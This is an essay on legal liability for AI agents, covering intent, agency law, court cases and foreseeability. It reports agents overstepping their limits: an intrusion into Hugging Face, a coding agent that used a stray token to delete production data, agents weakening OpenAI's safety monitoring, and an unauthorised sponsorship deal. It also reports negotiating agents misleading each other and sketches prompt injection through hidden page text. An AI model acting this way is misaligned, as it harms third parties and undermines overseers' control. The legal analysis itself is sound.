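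LASST also relies on section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2026. Under this section, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant cannot argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This stops OpenAI from blaming the agents, but it doesn't establish what OpenAI knew. OpenAI could still say that it did not know its agents would attack Hugging Face. It would then be denying that LASST has proved its case, not using the agents' autonomy as an excuse. LASST will presumably answer that this is the same excuse in different words. How the court resolves this could decide how much the new section helps claimants in any case that depends on a mental state.

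LASST must first show that it has the right to sue. Hugging Face, the obvious claimant, has not sued, which LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, attributes to "structural reasons". LASST is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private parties sue over unlawful or unfair business practices that have injured them. It claims as its injury the dozens of hours that staff took from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the incident. In a 2023 case that a doctors' association brought against an insurer, the California Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as an injury, provided the organisation did not spend that time on the lawsuit itself. If LASST cannot prove that anyone knew of the break-in, it may still be able to show that OpenAI's testing was "unfair", which the law prohibits separately.

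LASST is asking for an injunction, not damages. One proposed order would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing other people's computers without authorisation, directly or through agents. If a judge granted it in those words, LASST would face the same argument about whether OpenAI knew the next time an agent broke in.

An OpenAI spokesperson called the intrusion a serious incident and said the company had taken action in response, but called the lawsuit "completely without merit". Press coverage up to early December 2026 reports no ruling. California's attorney general sued separately on 16 November to force OpenAI to change its business practices, according to the Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI complained that this suit "appears to single out OpenAI", according to Stanciuc's *California sues OpenAI over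 the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (2026).

### Wilful blindness

A person who suspects the truth and deliberately avoids confirming it is wilfully blind, and courts treat her as if she knew. In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), a man drove a car into the United States with 110 pounds of marijuana in a hidden compartment. He knew about the compartment but said he did not know what was in it. The appeal court upheld his conviction because a jury could find that he had avoided looking so that he could later deny knowing about the drugs.

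The Supreme Court set out two requirements for wilful blindness in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case about deep fryers. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists, and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. The company in that case had copied a rival's fryer, then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Court distinguished wilful blindness from recklessness, in which a person merely knows of a substantial risk.

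Gervais and Nay want to apply the doctrine to companies that decline to test their AI systems. They argue that when a company deliberately avoids an available audit or stress test, a court may infer that the company knew what the test would have shown.

The argument for wilful blindness is persuasive where a company cancels a test because its engineers expect a bad result, or tells staff not to put their worries in writing. It is weaker where the company simply neglected to test. Under *Global-Tech* that is carelessness, or recklessness at most, because nobody took steps to stay ignorant. The doctrine also applies most naturally to facts that already exist, like the contents of a compartment. An agent's behaviour next week can only be predicted, and a company can sincerely expect a test to find nothing.

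OpenAI could argue that it ran the evaluation to learn what its models could do, which is hard to describe as avoiding knowledge. LASST's better argument would be that OpenAI restarted the agents on 7 July without finding out how far they had already got. Even if wilful blindness satisfies California's "knowingly", it would not obviously satisfy the CFAA, because a person can deliberately avoid learning about a break-in without having it as her conscious objective.

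### The programmer's knowledge in *Quoine v. B2C2*

When software acts and a legal rule depends on someone's state of mind, a court has to decide whose mind to examine. Singapore's highest court did so in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a contract case. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with an automated program. On 19 April 2017 a fault at Quoine cut its platform off from outside market prices. B2C2's program had a fallback price for when market data ran out. It was 10 bitcoin for one ether, roughly 250 times the real price of about 0.04 bitcoin. Other customers' accounts automatically bought ether from B2C2 at about the fallback price, and B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether.

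Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the other traders had been mistaken about the price and B2C2 had known it. But programs on both sides had made the contracts automatically, and nobody at B2C2 was watching.

Four of the five judges asked whether the programmer who wrote B2C2's software knew when he wrote it that anyone accepting such an offer would be making a mistake, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. They found that he had neither known nor intended this. He had chosen a price at which B2C2 would always be content to sell. B2C2 won. The majority was willing to consider anything he had learned between writing the program and the trades, so B2C2 could not have relied on his innocence if he had discovered the fault and left the program running.

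The test suits fixed code like B2C2's. That program was deterministic, so the same input always produced the same output, and the programmer had typed the fallback price himself. A lawyer could point to the line and ask him why he wrote 10. The program could only follow the plan he had written into it, so his reasons were the only ones behind the trade.

Nobody writes the corresponding line of code in a trained model. Its developer chooses the training data and rewards, and the training process sets the weights. If the sales manager's agent guesses a password, a lawyer can't ask anyone at the developer why they wrote that step. Hundreds of people may have worked on the model, but they finished before the manager thought of her task, so they would nearly always have known nothing about this break-in. The test that B2C2 passed because its programmer was innocent would therefore protect nearly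 every developer, however dangerous the model.

A court could adapt the test by looking at the person who wrote the agent's instructions, or at what the developer had learned from tests and complaints. This would work quite well for the manager who ordered a break-in, but the original difficulty remains for the manager who set an open-ended goal, because she knew what she wanted but not how the agent would get it. The trial judge in *Quoine* seems to have anticipated a problem like this, because he limited his reasoning to deterministic programs and left computers with "a mind of their own" to a later case.

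The fifth appeal judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning about the trades, and concluded that such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. Under his approach, a court need not examine the state of mind of whoever was behind the program, and the same test would apply to a trained model as easily as to B2C2's code.

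### A formal definition of intention

Some computer scientists have tried to define intention precisely enough to calculate it. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) describes a person by the probability she assigns to each outcome and the value, or utility, it has for her. Under the paper's definition, she intended a result if she would have had no reason to choose the same action had it made no difference to that result.

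Write EU for expected utility, *a* for the action she took, *a′* for an alternative and *O* for a set of outcomes. She intended to affect *O* by doing *a* if:

EU(*a*) ≤ the highest EU(*a′*) when *O* is certain to turn out just as it would have under *a*

An outcome can also count as intended if it belongs to a larger set of outcomes that passes this test and no smaller part of that set passes on its own. A further condition distinguishes the value the person hoped the outcome would have from the values she did not hope for.

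Suppose the price list is worth 100 to the sales manager, running the agent costs her 10, and doing nothing, her only alternative, is worth 0. If she can get the list only through a break-in, and she orders one that is sure to succeed, running the agent is worth 100 − 10 = 90. Now suppose the break-in was going to happen anyway and she would get the list whatever she did. Doing nothing would then be worth 100, so she would not run the agent. She therefore ran it to bring about the break-in, which means she intended the break-in.

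Next, suppose that the list is on public web pages. She thinks there is a 30% chance that the agent will also enter the rival's computers while collecting it, which would gain her nothing and cause her trouble worth 20. Running the agent is worth 100 − 10 − 6 = 84. If the same 30% risk existed whether or not she ran the agent, doing nothing would be worth −6. She would still run the agent, so she did not intend the break-in and was at most reckless about it.

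For the open-ended goal, suppose the manager thinks the agent has a 60% chance of finding the list in public, a 30% chance of getting it by breaking in when the public search fails, and a 10% chance of getting nothing. Running the agent is worth 90 − 10 = 80. If only the break-ins were going to happen anyway, doing nothing would be worth 30, and if only the public finds were, it would be worth 60. She would still run the agent in either case. If both were going to happen anyway, doing nothing would be worth 90 and she would not run it. Because it takes both to change her decision, the definition counts both as intended. She therefore intended the break-in she was relying on as a fallback, even though she thought it unlikely and would have preferred the public route.

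In the second case, this definition separates a manager for whom the break-in was part of the plan from one for whom it was an unwelcome side effect, a distinction that the words "whatever it takes" do not make. But the definition departs from the law when the side effect is almost certain. If the chance of the unwelcome break-in rises from 30% to 99%, the calculation still shows no intention, while a court would say that the manager knew it would happen. Hal Ashton's *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2022) addresses this with a separate definition of oblique intent, which covers side effects that the person foresees as almost certain.

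A court would have to estimate the manager's probabilities and utilities from her messages, her choice of tools and what she had been told about the agent, which is the same evidence that juries use now. With the definition, jurors would know more exactly what to look for, such as any sign that she was counting on a break-in. It does not help with a manager who never considered a break-in, because for her its probability was zero and it could not have affected her choice.

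### Reading intent from the system, or doing without it

Ashton was interested in applying his definitions to algorithms themselves. In a related proposal, Gervais and Nay suggest that a judge should sometimes treat an AI system's conduct as intentional and attribute it to the people behind the system. They reject punishing the machine or giving it legal personality. Five factors would guide the judge: how independently the system acts, how persistently it pursues a goal, whether its design encourages people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and how risky the setting is. A system might meet the threshold in a civil case but not in a criminal one.

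Gervais and Nay support the second factor with an experiment. An agent had to build a working web server with a login system while the researchers' software sabotaged its work with missing components, refused permissions, port conflicts and corrupted settings. In 50 trials it never switched to a different goal, even when it gave up. It hardly ever repeated a failed command, and usually tried another method. It finished the task most often when all four kinds of sabotage were active together, apparently because it then abandoned the blocked tools and built the server some other way. Gervais and Nay point out that courts treat this kind of persistence in a human as a sign of purpose. In their second experiment, negotiating agents misled each other without being told to.

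The coding agent Claude Code built and ran both experiments and made the first evaluation of the results, with little human direction. The trials also had no human comparison group. The bigger difficulty is that the agent was persistent about the task it had been given, which was building a server. If the sales manager's agent is equally persistent about getting a price list, that is good evidence that somebody wanted the list, which nobody disputes, but not that she wanted a break-in. Her denial may even be more believable if the agent finds its own way around obstacles, since she could not have known what it would do.

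Gervais and Nay suggest that when a company controls a system but can't explain its behaviour, a court might draw an inference against the company or demand less proof from the claimant. There are good reasons to put that burden on the company, but its inability to explain the system isn't evidence that anyone meant harm. A court that took this approach would appear to find intent when it had changed who has to prove it.

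The experiments support the argument about recklessness more strongly. If agents respond to a blocked route by inventing another, a manager who gives one an urgent goal and no lawful way to reach it should expect it to do something unusual. Gervais and Nay argue that, as such findings become widely known, deployers in high-risk fields will find it harder to claim that they were unaware of the risk. This argument depends on what the deployer knew, so it applies equally if the machine has no intentions.

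Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin would mostly stop looking for intent. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) treats AI programs as agents that create risks for others but intend nothing. As Gervais and Nay quote it, the law has "two basic strategies" for such an actor. It can ascribe an intention to the actor or hold it to a standard of behaviour, usually reasonableness. Ayres and Balkin favour objective standards of this kind and would apply them to the people and companies that design and use the programs.

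Under their approach, the rival would have to prove that the sales manager or the developer failed to take reasonable precautions against a break-in, not what the sales manager was thinking. This makes the second case much easier to win and gives the rival some chance in the third. The judges in *Quoine* would also not have had to inquire into the programmer's state of mind.

The drawback is that an objective standard treats the manager who hoped for a break-in like the one who was careless. This hardly matters for compensation, because the rival has lost the same price list either way, but it matters a great deal for punishment. In *Morissette*, the Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that a man meant to steal before he could be convicted of a theft-like crime. A hacking offence based on unreasonable conduct alone could send people to prison for a mistake. Gervais and Nay have a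 similar worry about stretching criminal law, and think that civil claims and regulators should usually deal with harm done by AI.

The law could sensibly keep requiring proof of intent for serious crimes and use objective standards for compensation and for court orders to change dangerous practices. The manager who never thought of a break-in would then have no reason to fear prison, but she would still have to justify the access she gave the agent and the limits she set on it.

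## Authorisation: what an instruction permits

A manager may have permitted her AI agent to do something she never intended, and she or her company may then be held responsible for it. When one person acts for another, courts settle such questions with the law of agency, which calls the first person the "agent" and the second the "principal". Where AI agents are also involved, "representative" is a less confusing word for the first person.

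### How a representative binds a principal

Suppose a factory owner employs a buyer and tells him to keep the machines supplied with steel, spending no more than £5,000 on any order. The buyer has actual authority for an act if he reasonably believes, from what the owner has said or done, that the owner wants him to do it. His authority covers steps the job needs, such as arranging delivery, even if nobody mentioned them. It doesn't cover a £20,000 order, because he knows that exceeds his limit.

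The factory may still have to pay for a £20,000 order. If it gave its buyer the title of head buyer, and head buyers in that trade commonly place orders of this size, a supplier can reasonably believe he has the power to place them. Lawyers call this apparent authority. The supplier's belief has to come from something the factory did, so the buyer's own assurances aren't enough. But a private limit that the supplier never heard of doesn't protect the factory.

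The factory can also approve the order afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. If it learns what the buyer did and uses the steel anyway, the law treats the order as though he had authority from the start. The factory normally has to know the important facts, and it must accept or reject the whole deal, so it can't keep the steel and refuse to pay.

Software can't be a representative in this sense. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of US case law, classes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when the programs malfunction in ways nobody anticipated. But much of agency law is about the principal's conduct, and those parts still work if the factory replaces its buyer with an AI agent.

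Apparent authority adapts best to software, because a supplier who receives an order from the factory's account has the same reason to trust it whether a person or a program sent it. Actual authority is harder to adapt because it depends on what the representative reasonably believed, and the law does not recognise beliefs in software. A court could instead consider what a reasonable person would have understood from the same instruction. Ratification also adapts fairly well, though a company that never looks at what its agent did may not know enough to ratify it. That excuse is weaker if the company knows it hasn't looked and accepts the result anyway.

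The representative's own liability does not carry over to an AI agent. A human buyer who exceeds his authority may have to compensate the supplier or lose his job, or both, so he has good reason to ask first. An AI agent has no money or job to lose, so the whole loss falls on one of the companies.

### Contracts that software makes

Legislators dealt with automated orders long before AI agents existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 template that nearly every US state has enacted, calls the programs that place such orders "electronic agents" but treats them as tools. Under section 14, a program can form a contract with a person or with another program, and two programs can do so even if no person knew of or reviewed what they did. The factory therefore can't escape an order merely because no employee saw it. Section 14 leaves the contract's terms to other law and has no special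 rule for an order that the factory's software should never have placed.

The United Nations commission on trade law, UNCITRAL, went further in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, which takes effect only where a country enacts it. Unless the parties have agreed on how to attribute automated acts, article 7 attributes an act to the person who uses the system for that purpose. An unexpected result does not by itself undo this. Under article 8, however, the other party can't rely on an act that the user could not reasonably have expected if that party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

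Article 8 helps only with mistakes that the other party should notice. Suppose the factory's AI agent orders 4,000 tonnes of steel when the factory has never bought more than 40. The order counts as the factory's, but a regular supplier should see that something is wrong, so it probably can't enforce the order. If the agent mistakenly orders 60 tonnes, the supplier has no reason to be suspicious and the factory has to pay.

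This is close to the test that Jonathan Mance proposed in his dissent in *Quoine*. But the US Act and the Model Law are about contracts, so neither would settle who is accountable for a deleted database or a break-in.

### "The system said it, not us"

Companies have also tried to deny responsibility for what their systems tell people. In November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who had to travel after a grandmother's death, that passengers could claim the reduced bereavement fare after buying a ticket. The chatbot linked to a page with the airline's policy, which did not allow this, and Air Canada refused the refund.

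In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia understood Air Canada to be arguing that its chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. The tribunal held the airline just as responsible for the chatbot's answers as for the rest of its website (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*). It awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, so the case is better evidence of how judges react to the argument than of settled law.

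A German court went further on 28 May 2026, in a ruling that became widely known in June. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries it places above search results, had linked two publishing companies to subscription scams. The Munich Regional Court ordered Google to stop repeating most of the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* sets out the court's reasons:

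- The summaries were in Google's own words and followed their own structure, which made them more than a list of other people's pages.
- They contained claims that appeared in none of the linked sources. The article that both summaries cited first did not mention the publishers.
- The publishers could not sue the linked websites over statements that those websites had never made. If Google had to remove only obvious violations, the publishers might have no remedy.

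Google argued that people know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court answered that many readers take a self-contained statement at face value, and that readers' ability to check it does not excuse whoever published it. The court did not decide whether Google would have been liable before anyone complained, because the publishers had already written to Google in February.

The ruling is preliminary, and *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that Google was preparing to appeal. Google told The Decoder that the summaries are designed to "reflect" information already on the web (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026), but that defence is weak for claims that were on none of the linked pages. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) points out that other German courts have been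 moving in the same direction. One of their cases, from Hamm, can go to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, whose view would carry much more weight.

Nobody at Air Canada or Google had approved the false statements, and Air Canada's written policy contradicted its chatbot. This did not help either company, because each had chosen to make its system available to the public. Schneier would apply the same principle generally and treat AI agents as "agents of the person or organization that deploys them". This oversimplifies the law of agency, since software can't be a representative. It works better as a rule of attribution, at least where a system makes statements to the public on the company's own pages.

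### *Mobley v. Workday*

Workday sells software that screens job applications for other companies. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs through it and was rejected every time, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, explains that federal discrimination law applies to "any agent" of an employer as well as to the employer.

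In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim that Workday was an "employment agency" but allowed the claim that it was the employers' agent, according to Seyfarth's *Mobley v. Workday* (2024). The alleged agent is Workday the company, which a court can hold liable without treating software as a person. Lin relied on Mobley's allegation that the software recommends some candidates and rejects others, and so takes part in the decision instead of mechanically applying the employer's criteria. She saw nothing in the discrimination statutes that distinguishes delegating a task to an automated agent from delegating it to a human one.

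Mobley's claims of deliberate discrimination failed at that stage. The surviving claims are about disparate impact, meaning that a hiring practice disproportionately harms a protected group, whatever anyone intended. On Mobley's theory, it is enough that employers gave Workday the job of rejecting applicants and that Workday did it in a discriminatory way, even if no employer told it to discriminate.

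A principal must have some control over its agent, which is difficult to show here because employers can't inspect Workday's proprietary rules. Chang answers that an unused right of control is enough, and that employers keep one because they can reconfigure features, audit results, overrule individual rejections or end the contract. The power to overrule a rejection is much better evidence of control than the power to end a contract, which proves little because every customer has it. Chang would also exclude a company that supplies a database but does not score candidates.

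In May 2025 Lin let the age discrimination claim go ahead as a nationwide collective action, and Workday disclosed that its software had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. *The Workday AI litigation moves forward* (Fellows, 2026) reports that by early July 2026 she had largely denied Workday's latest motion to dismiss, although the law firm Duane Morris describes that ruling as mainly procedural. No court has yet decided whether Workday was the employers' agent or whether its software discriminated.

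### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

An agent that works on somebody else's website may need permission from both the user who sends it and the site's owner. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an AI assistant that can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. Although customers wanted to use it there, Amazon told Perplexity to keep out, then sued in November 2025 under the federal hacking law, the CFAA, and California's equivalent.

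Amazon won the first stage of the case on 9 March 2026, when Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to stop. She found that a customer's permission did not replace Amazon's, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). An appeal court reached a similar result in 2016 in Facebook's case against Power Ventures. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that, under that ruling, a platform could shut out another company even if users had willingly given that company their passwords.

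The same appeal court, the Ninth Circuit, overturned Chesney's order on 4 August in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026). The judges concentrated on who had accessed Amazon's computers. The assistant runs in the browser on the customer's machine. It sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, but on the evidence before the court those servers never contacted Amazon directly. The judges called the assistant "a tool, not a person" and concluded that the customer was the one accessing Amazon with its help. Perplexity had therefore probably not accessed Amazon, so the judges did not have to choose between the customer's consent and Amazon's refusal.

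They also noted that the CFAA is mainly a criminal statute, so courts resolve real ambiguities in the defendant's favour. Under Amazon's interpretation, ordinary shoppers might have been guilty of helping Perplexity commit a crime.

The judges ruled narrowly, leaving open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence) and whether a company with more control over its assistant might count as accessing a site itself. Amazon can still restrict assistants through the terms its customers accept. If it does, the customer who sends an assistant may be the one breaking the contract, even though Perplexity designed the assistant and chose not to have it identify itself.

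On 18 August, Amazon asked for a rehearing, according to Yona, a legal writer at FindLaw. MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026) reports that a software industry group supported the request, complaining of "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for the agent's actions. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

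On 21 September Amazon filed a new version of its complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeal judges. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports Amazon's allegation that Perplexity's own servers contradicted what the company had told the judges. If Amazon can prove that the servers did more than the judges believed, the August ruling may not protect Perplexity for long. Press coverage up to early December 2026 reports no decision on the new complaint.

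### Why ordinary language leaves authority unclear

In these cases the parties at least knew what the system was supposed to do. An instruction to an AI agent is often a single sentence that gives a goal but doesn't specify how to achieve it. A person given a goal works out the steps from experience and usually senses which ones they should ask about first.

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes how Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he ended up paying nearly €4,000 to attend. He had authorised the agent to contact people, and sponsorship is a real way of getting into such an event, but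 few human assistants would have agreed to it without waking him.

Access makes the problem worse because companies often give an agent an existing account, with all its powers, since setting up a narrower one takes time. The PocketOS agent found a token that worked, but that proved only what Railway's system would accept. Credentials that record the task as well as the access might narrow the difference between what an agent can do and what it is authorised to do. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.

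An agent can also act on instructions from strangers. A language model receives its user's request and the contents of a web page as one stream of text, and it may follow a sentence in the page as if the user had written it. Security researchers call planting such a sentence prompt injection, and an attacker can hide it in white letters on a white background. The hidden text cannot give an agent actual authority, because that has to come from the principal. But to the supplier, the resulting order looks like any other from the factory's account. A supplier who planted the text could not rely on the order, but an innocent supplier whose site somebody else had altered would have a much better claim.

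### "Clear the backlog by Friday"

Suppose an online retailer has 3,000 unanswered customer messages, and the support manager tells an AI agent to "clear the backlog by Friday". The agent has administrator access to the support system, so it can answer, close or delete messages, pay refunds and change the system's settings. What she authorised depends on whether a court looks at her words alone, at what a reasonable employee would have understood them to mean, or at what the agent's access allowed.

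| What the agent does | Her words alone | A reasonable employee's understanding | The access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers messages and closes them | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Closes 900 old messages without answering | Permitted | Doubtful; depends on past practice | Permitted |
| Pays £12,000 in disputed refunds | Not mentioned | Permitted only within the usual staff limits | Permitted |
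| Turns off the rule that a second person must approve refunds | Not mentioned | Not permitted | Permitted |
| Deletes all 3,000 messages | Permitted | Not permitted | Permitted |

Her words alone are a poor guide, because they cover deleting everything, which would clear the backlog by Friday, but not even a £5 refund for a broken mug. The access is easy to prove because the system records it, but it covers every act in the table, whether good work or a disaster. The reasonable employee's understanding matches the law of actual authority and gives the most sensible answers, but it is the hardest to prove. For the 900 old messages, a court would need to know how the support team usually treats old messages and whether anyone had told the agent.

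If she learns on Friday that the agent closed 900 messages unread, and she then reports the empty queue to her director as a success, she has in effect ratified the closures. She probably hasn't if she sees only that the queue is empty. But if she finds out later and says nothing, her silence could reasonably count as permission for the next agent or employee to do the same.

Her permission may not matter to a customer. Someone who received a £400 refund from the retailer's account can usually rely on apparent authority, unless the amount was obviously a mistake. A customer who lost evidence for a warranty claim when the agent deleted the messages would ask whether the retailer had been careless.

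### Whether a written prohibition protects the creator

Suppose the manager had added "do not delete anything". That instruction would remove any actual authority to delete. It would also be good evidence that she did not intend a deletion, which would help her greatly in a criminal case and in a dispute with her employer.

The prohibition would help the retailer much less against outsiders. If it had been "never refund more than £50" and the agent had promised a customer £400 in writing, the customer could not have known about the limit. Air Canada was in a similar position and was held liable even though it had published its policy. Employers have also long been liable for some acts they had forbidden their employees to do.

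Prohibitions also tend to cover only the means their writers thought of. The agent could close every message in a system that erases closed messages after a day, without giving a delete command. The PocketOS agent's rule against destructive git commands had the same weakness.

A prohibition can count against the person who wrote it. By forbidding deletion, the manager showed she had thought of it, yet she left the agent able to do it. If she could have prevented it in a few minutes, the customer's lawyer will ask why she didn't. The same goes for a developer whose terms tell customers not to give its agent administrator access, but whose product accepts that access without a warning. The terms may limit what those customers can claim, but other people harmed by the agent never agreed to them. A creator who wants protection should enforce the limit in software and keep the written rule as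 a second precaution.

### Tying liability to the task or to the authority

Yao proposes that courts start from the task. A judge would take the particular step that caused harm and use the agent's log to answer four questions:

1. Had a person set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of smaller goals or actions connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the agent's stated abilities and the permissions it held?
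4. Did the step cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation, for example because it was irreversible or legally significant?

If the step was an unauthorised means to the user's goal, Yao compares the user to a client who hires an independent contractor and specifies the result but not the method. The client is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. Liability would fall on the developer or deployer that let the agent act without suitable limits. If the agent had replaced the user's goal with one of its own, Yao would hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design.

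The agent would have to describe any high-risk step and get the user's approval before taking it. A user who knowingly switched on an autonomous mode might bear more of the blame, but only for risks that the product had explained. General permission to "send replies autonomously" would not cover inventing defamatory claims.

This works reasonably well in the backlog case. Deleting the messages was connected to the manager's goal, but it was irreversible and nobody confirmed it. The manager would not be liable just for giving the instruction. The retailer would have to explain the administrator access, and the developer would have to explain the lack of a confirmation step. The question about permissions adds little here because the access allowed everything.

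The comparison with a contractor is less convincing. A person who hires a human contractor can escape liability partly because the victim can sue the contractor. Yao puts the developer in the contractor's place, but the developer never took on the job and may not know it exists. In the Davos case, Yao's rules would help decide who should bear Heyneman's loss, but whether he owed the 24,000 francs is a matter of contract and depends on what the organisers could reasonably believe about his agent's powers.

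Confirmation is also a weaker safeguard than Yao's proposal needs. The high-risk category includes steps that affect third parties, which, read literally, covers all 3,000 replies to customers. Most of the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment missed a dangerous command among far fewer requests. Yao accepts that users may start approving everything by habit, and that nobody has tested the framework against court decisions. Confirmation would be more useful for a few drastic acts, such as deleting records or signing contracts above a fixed sum.

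*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) starts from the system's behaviour. (Hannah Chang is not the Chang who wrote about Workday.) Its example is a user who asks an AI agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates further agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The request is too general to show that the user chose to copy anything or knew it would happen, and the user may have had no practical way to supervise the agents. The developer can reply that its product has many lawful uses.

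They propose that courts treat the system's pursuit of goals as indirect evidence of intent, its predictions as evidence of foresight, and its safety features as evidence of care. A causal diagram would then connect this evidence to the developers, deployers and users involved. Safety features are the most useful of the three, because people chose them. As in Gervais and Nay's experiments, the system's pursuit of a goal is weak evidence of which methods the user had allowed.

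Mukherjee and Chang also mention a Roman rule that tied liability to authority more directly. Roman law gave enslaved people no legal personality, but a master could let a slave trade with a fund called a *peculium*. The master was fully liable for deals he had ordered, but only up to the fund's value for other deals connected with it. Mukherjee and Chang use this as a historical example of a legal fiction and do not propose to revive it. In a modern version, a company could give its purchasing agent £10,000 and owe no more than that on contracts it had not specifically ordered.

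Capping liability at the agent's spending limit might work for contracts, if suppliers could check the limit before accepting an order, but it would be a bad rule for other harm. Deleting a database costs nothing, so an agent with no budget can ruin a business. A cap would also let the company that created the risk decide how much its victims could recover.

The authority a company grants its agent is more useful as a minimum for the company's liability than as a cap on it. If a company had to answer to outsiders for everything its agent's access allowed it to do, claimants could prove their case from the access records, and the company would have a strong reason to give each agent only the access it needed. This would be harsh where an attacker had planted the instruction, but the company is better able than its customers to limit the damage. Yao's questions about the task would be more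 useful later, in settling who ultimately bears the cost. The retailer would compensate its customers first, then argue with the developer about what "clear the backlog" had meant.

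## Foresight: what a creator should have expected

The retailer and the developer may each argue that it should not have to pay for the deleted messages because it never expected the agent to delete anything. That is no defence to negligence if a reasonable company in the same position would have expected the deletion.

### The kind of harm, not its exact course

A defendant can be liable without having foreseen the details of an accident. In *Hughes v. Lord Advocate* (1963), post office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended, with lit paraffin lamps around it. A boy of eight knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that nobody would have predicted, and he was badly burned. The House of Lords held the Post Office liable because anyone could foresee that a child playing with the lamps might burn himself.

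The Court of Appeal reached the opposite result in *Doughty v. Turner* (1964). A cover fell into a vat of molten chemicals at a factory, and the chemicals erupted and burned a worker. A splash was foreseeable, but the eruption came from a chemical reaction that nobody then knew about. The judges treated it as a different kind of accident from a splash. If they had described the accident as "burns from hot liquid after something falls in", the worker would probably have won.

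Lawyers can describe the PocketOS deletion just as flexibly:

- An AI system does some damage.
- A coding agent deletes production data.
- A coding agent that cannot log in finds another credential and uses it.
- This agent uses a token meant for web domains to delete one particular volume on 24 April.

Whether a creator could have foreseen a harm depends on how specifically the harm is described. Describing it only as some damage done by an AI system would make every creator liable, because everybody could foresee that, while specifying the particular token and date would excuse them all.

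American law has a sensible way to choose between descriptions of the harm. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct careless. A court can therefore ask what the omitted precaution was meant to prevent. The reason to limit a token's powers is that whoever gets hold of it might delete something important. A defendant can foresee that risk without knowing who will find the token or when. On this approach, the PocketOS deletion was a foreseeable kind of harm, and the remaining question is whether the precaution was worth taking.

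### The Hand formula

Almost any harm is foreseeable to some degree, and the law does not require every possible precaution. Judge Learned Hand proposed a test in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), after a barge with nobody on board broke loose in New York harbour and sank. The owner is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Because a precaution rarely removes the whole risk, economists usually compare its cost with the expected loss it would avoid.

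Suppose a software company gives its coding agent a token that can delete anything in the company's hosting account. All the figures here are invented. The agent has a 2% chance of destroying production data in a given year, which would cost the company and its customers $400,000. The company considers three precautions, each added to the ones before it.

| Precaution | Yearly cost | Effect | Expected loss avoided per year | Required? |
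|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the token to the staging environment | $3,000 | Chance falls from 2% to 0.2% | 1.8% × $400,000 = $7,200 | Yes |
| Delay every deletion by 48 hours | $500 | Loss falls from $400,000 to $20,000 | 0.2% × $380,000 = $760 | Yes |
| Have a person approve every command | $60,000 | Chance falls from 0.2% to 0.1% | 0.1% × $20,000 = $20 | No |

Limiting the token removes nine-tenths of the risk, so it is worth $3,000 only if the original chance of a deletion exceeds about 0.8%. If a reasonable company would have put the chance at 0.1%, leaving the token alone was not careless. Foreseeability then depends on what estimate was reasonable at the time, and every published incident raises that estimate.

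The loss includes what other people would lose. If customers would bear $300,000 of the $400,000, a company that counted only its own $100,000 would value the narrower token at $1,800 a year and would not adopt it.

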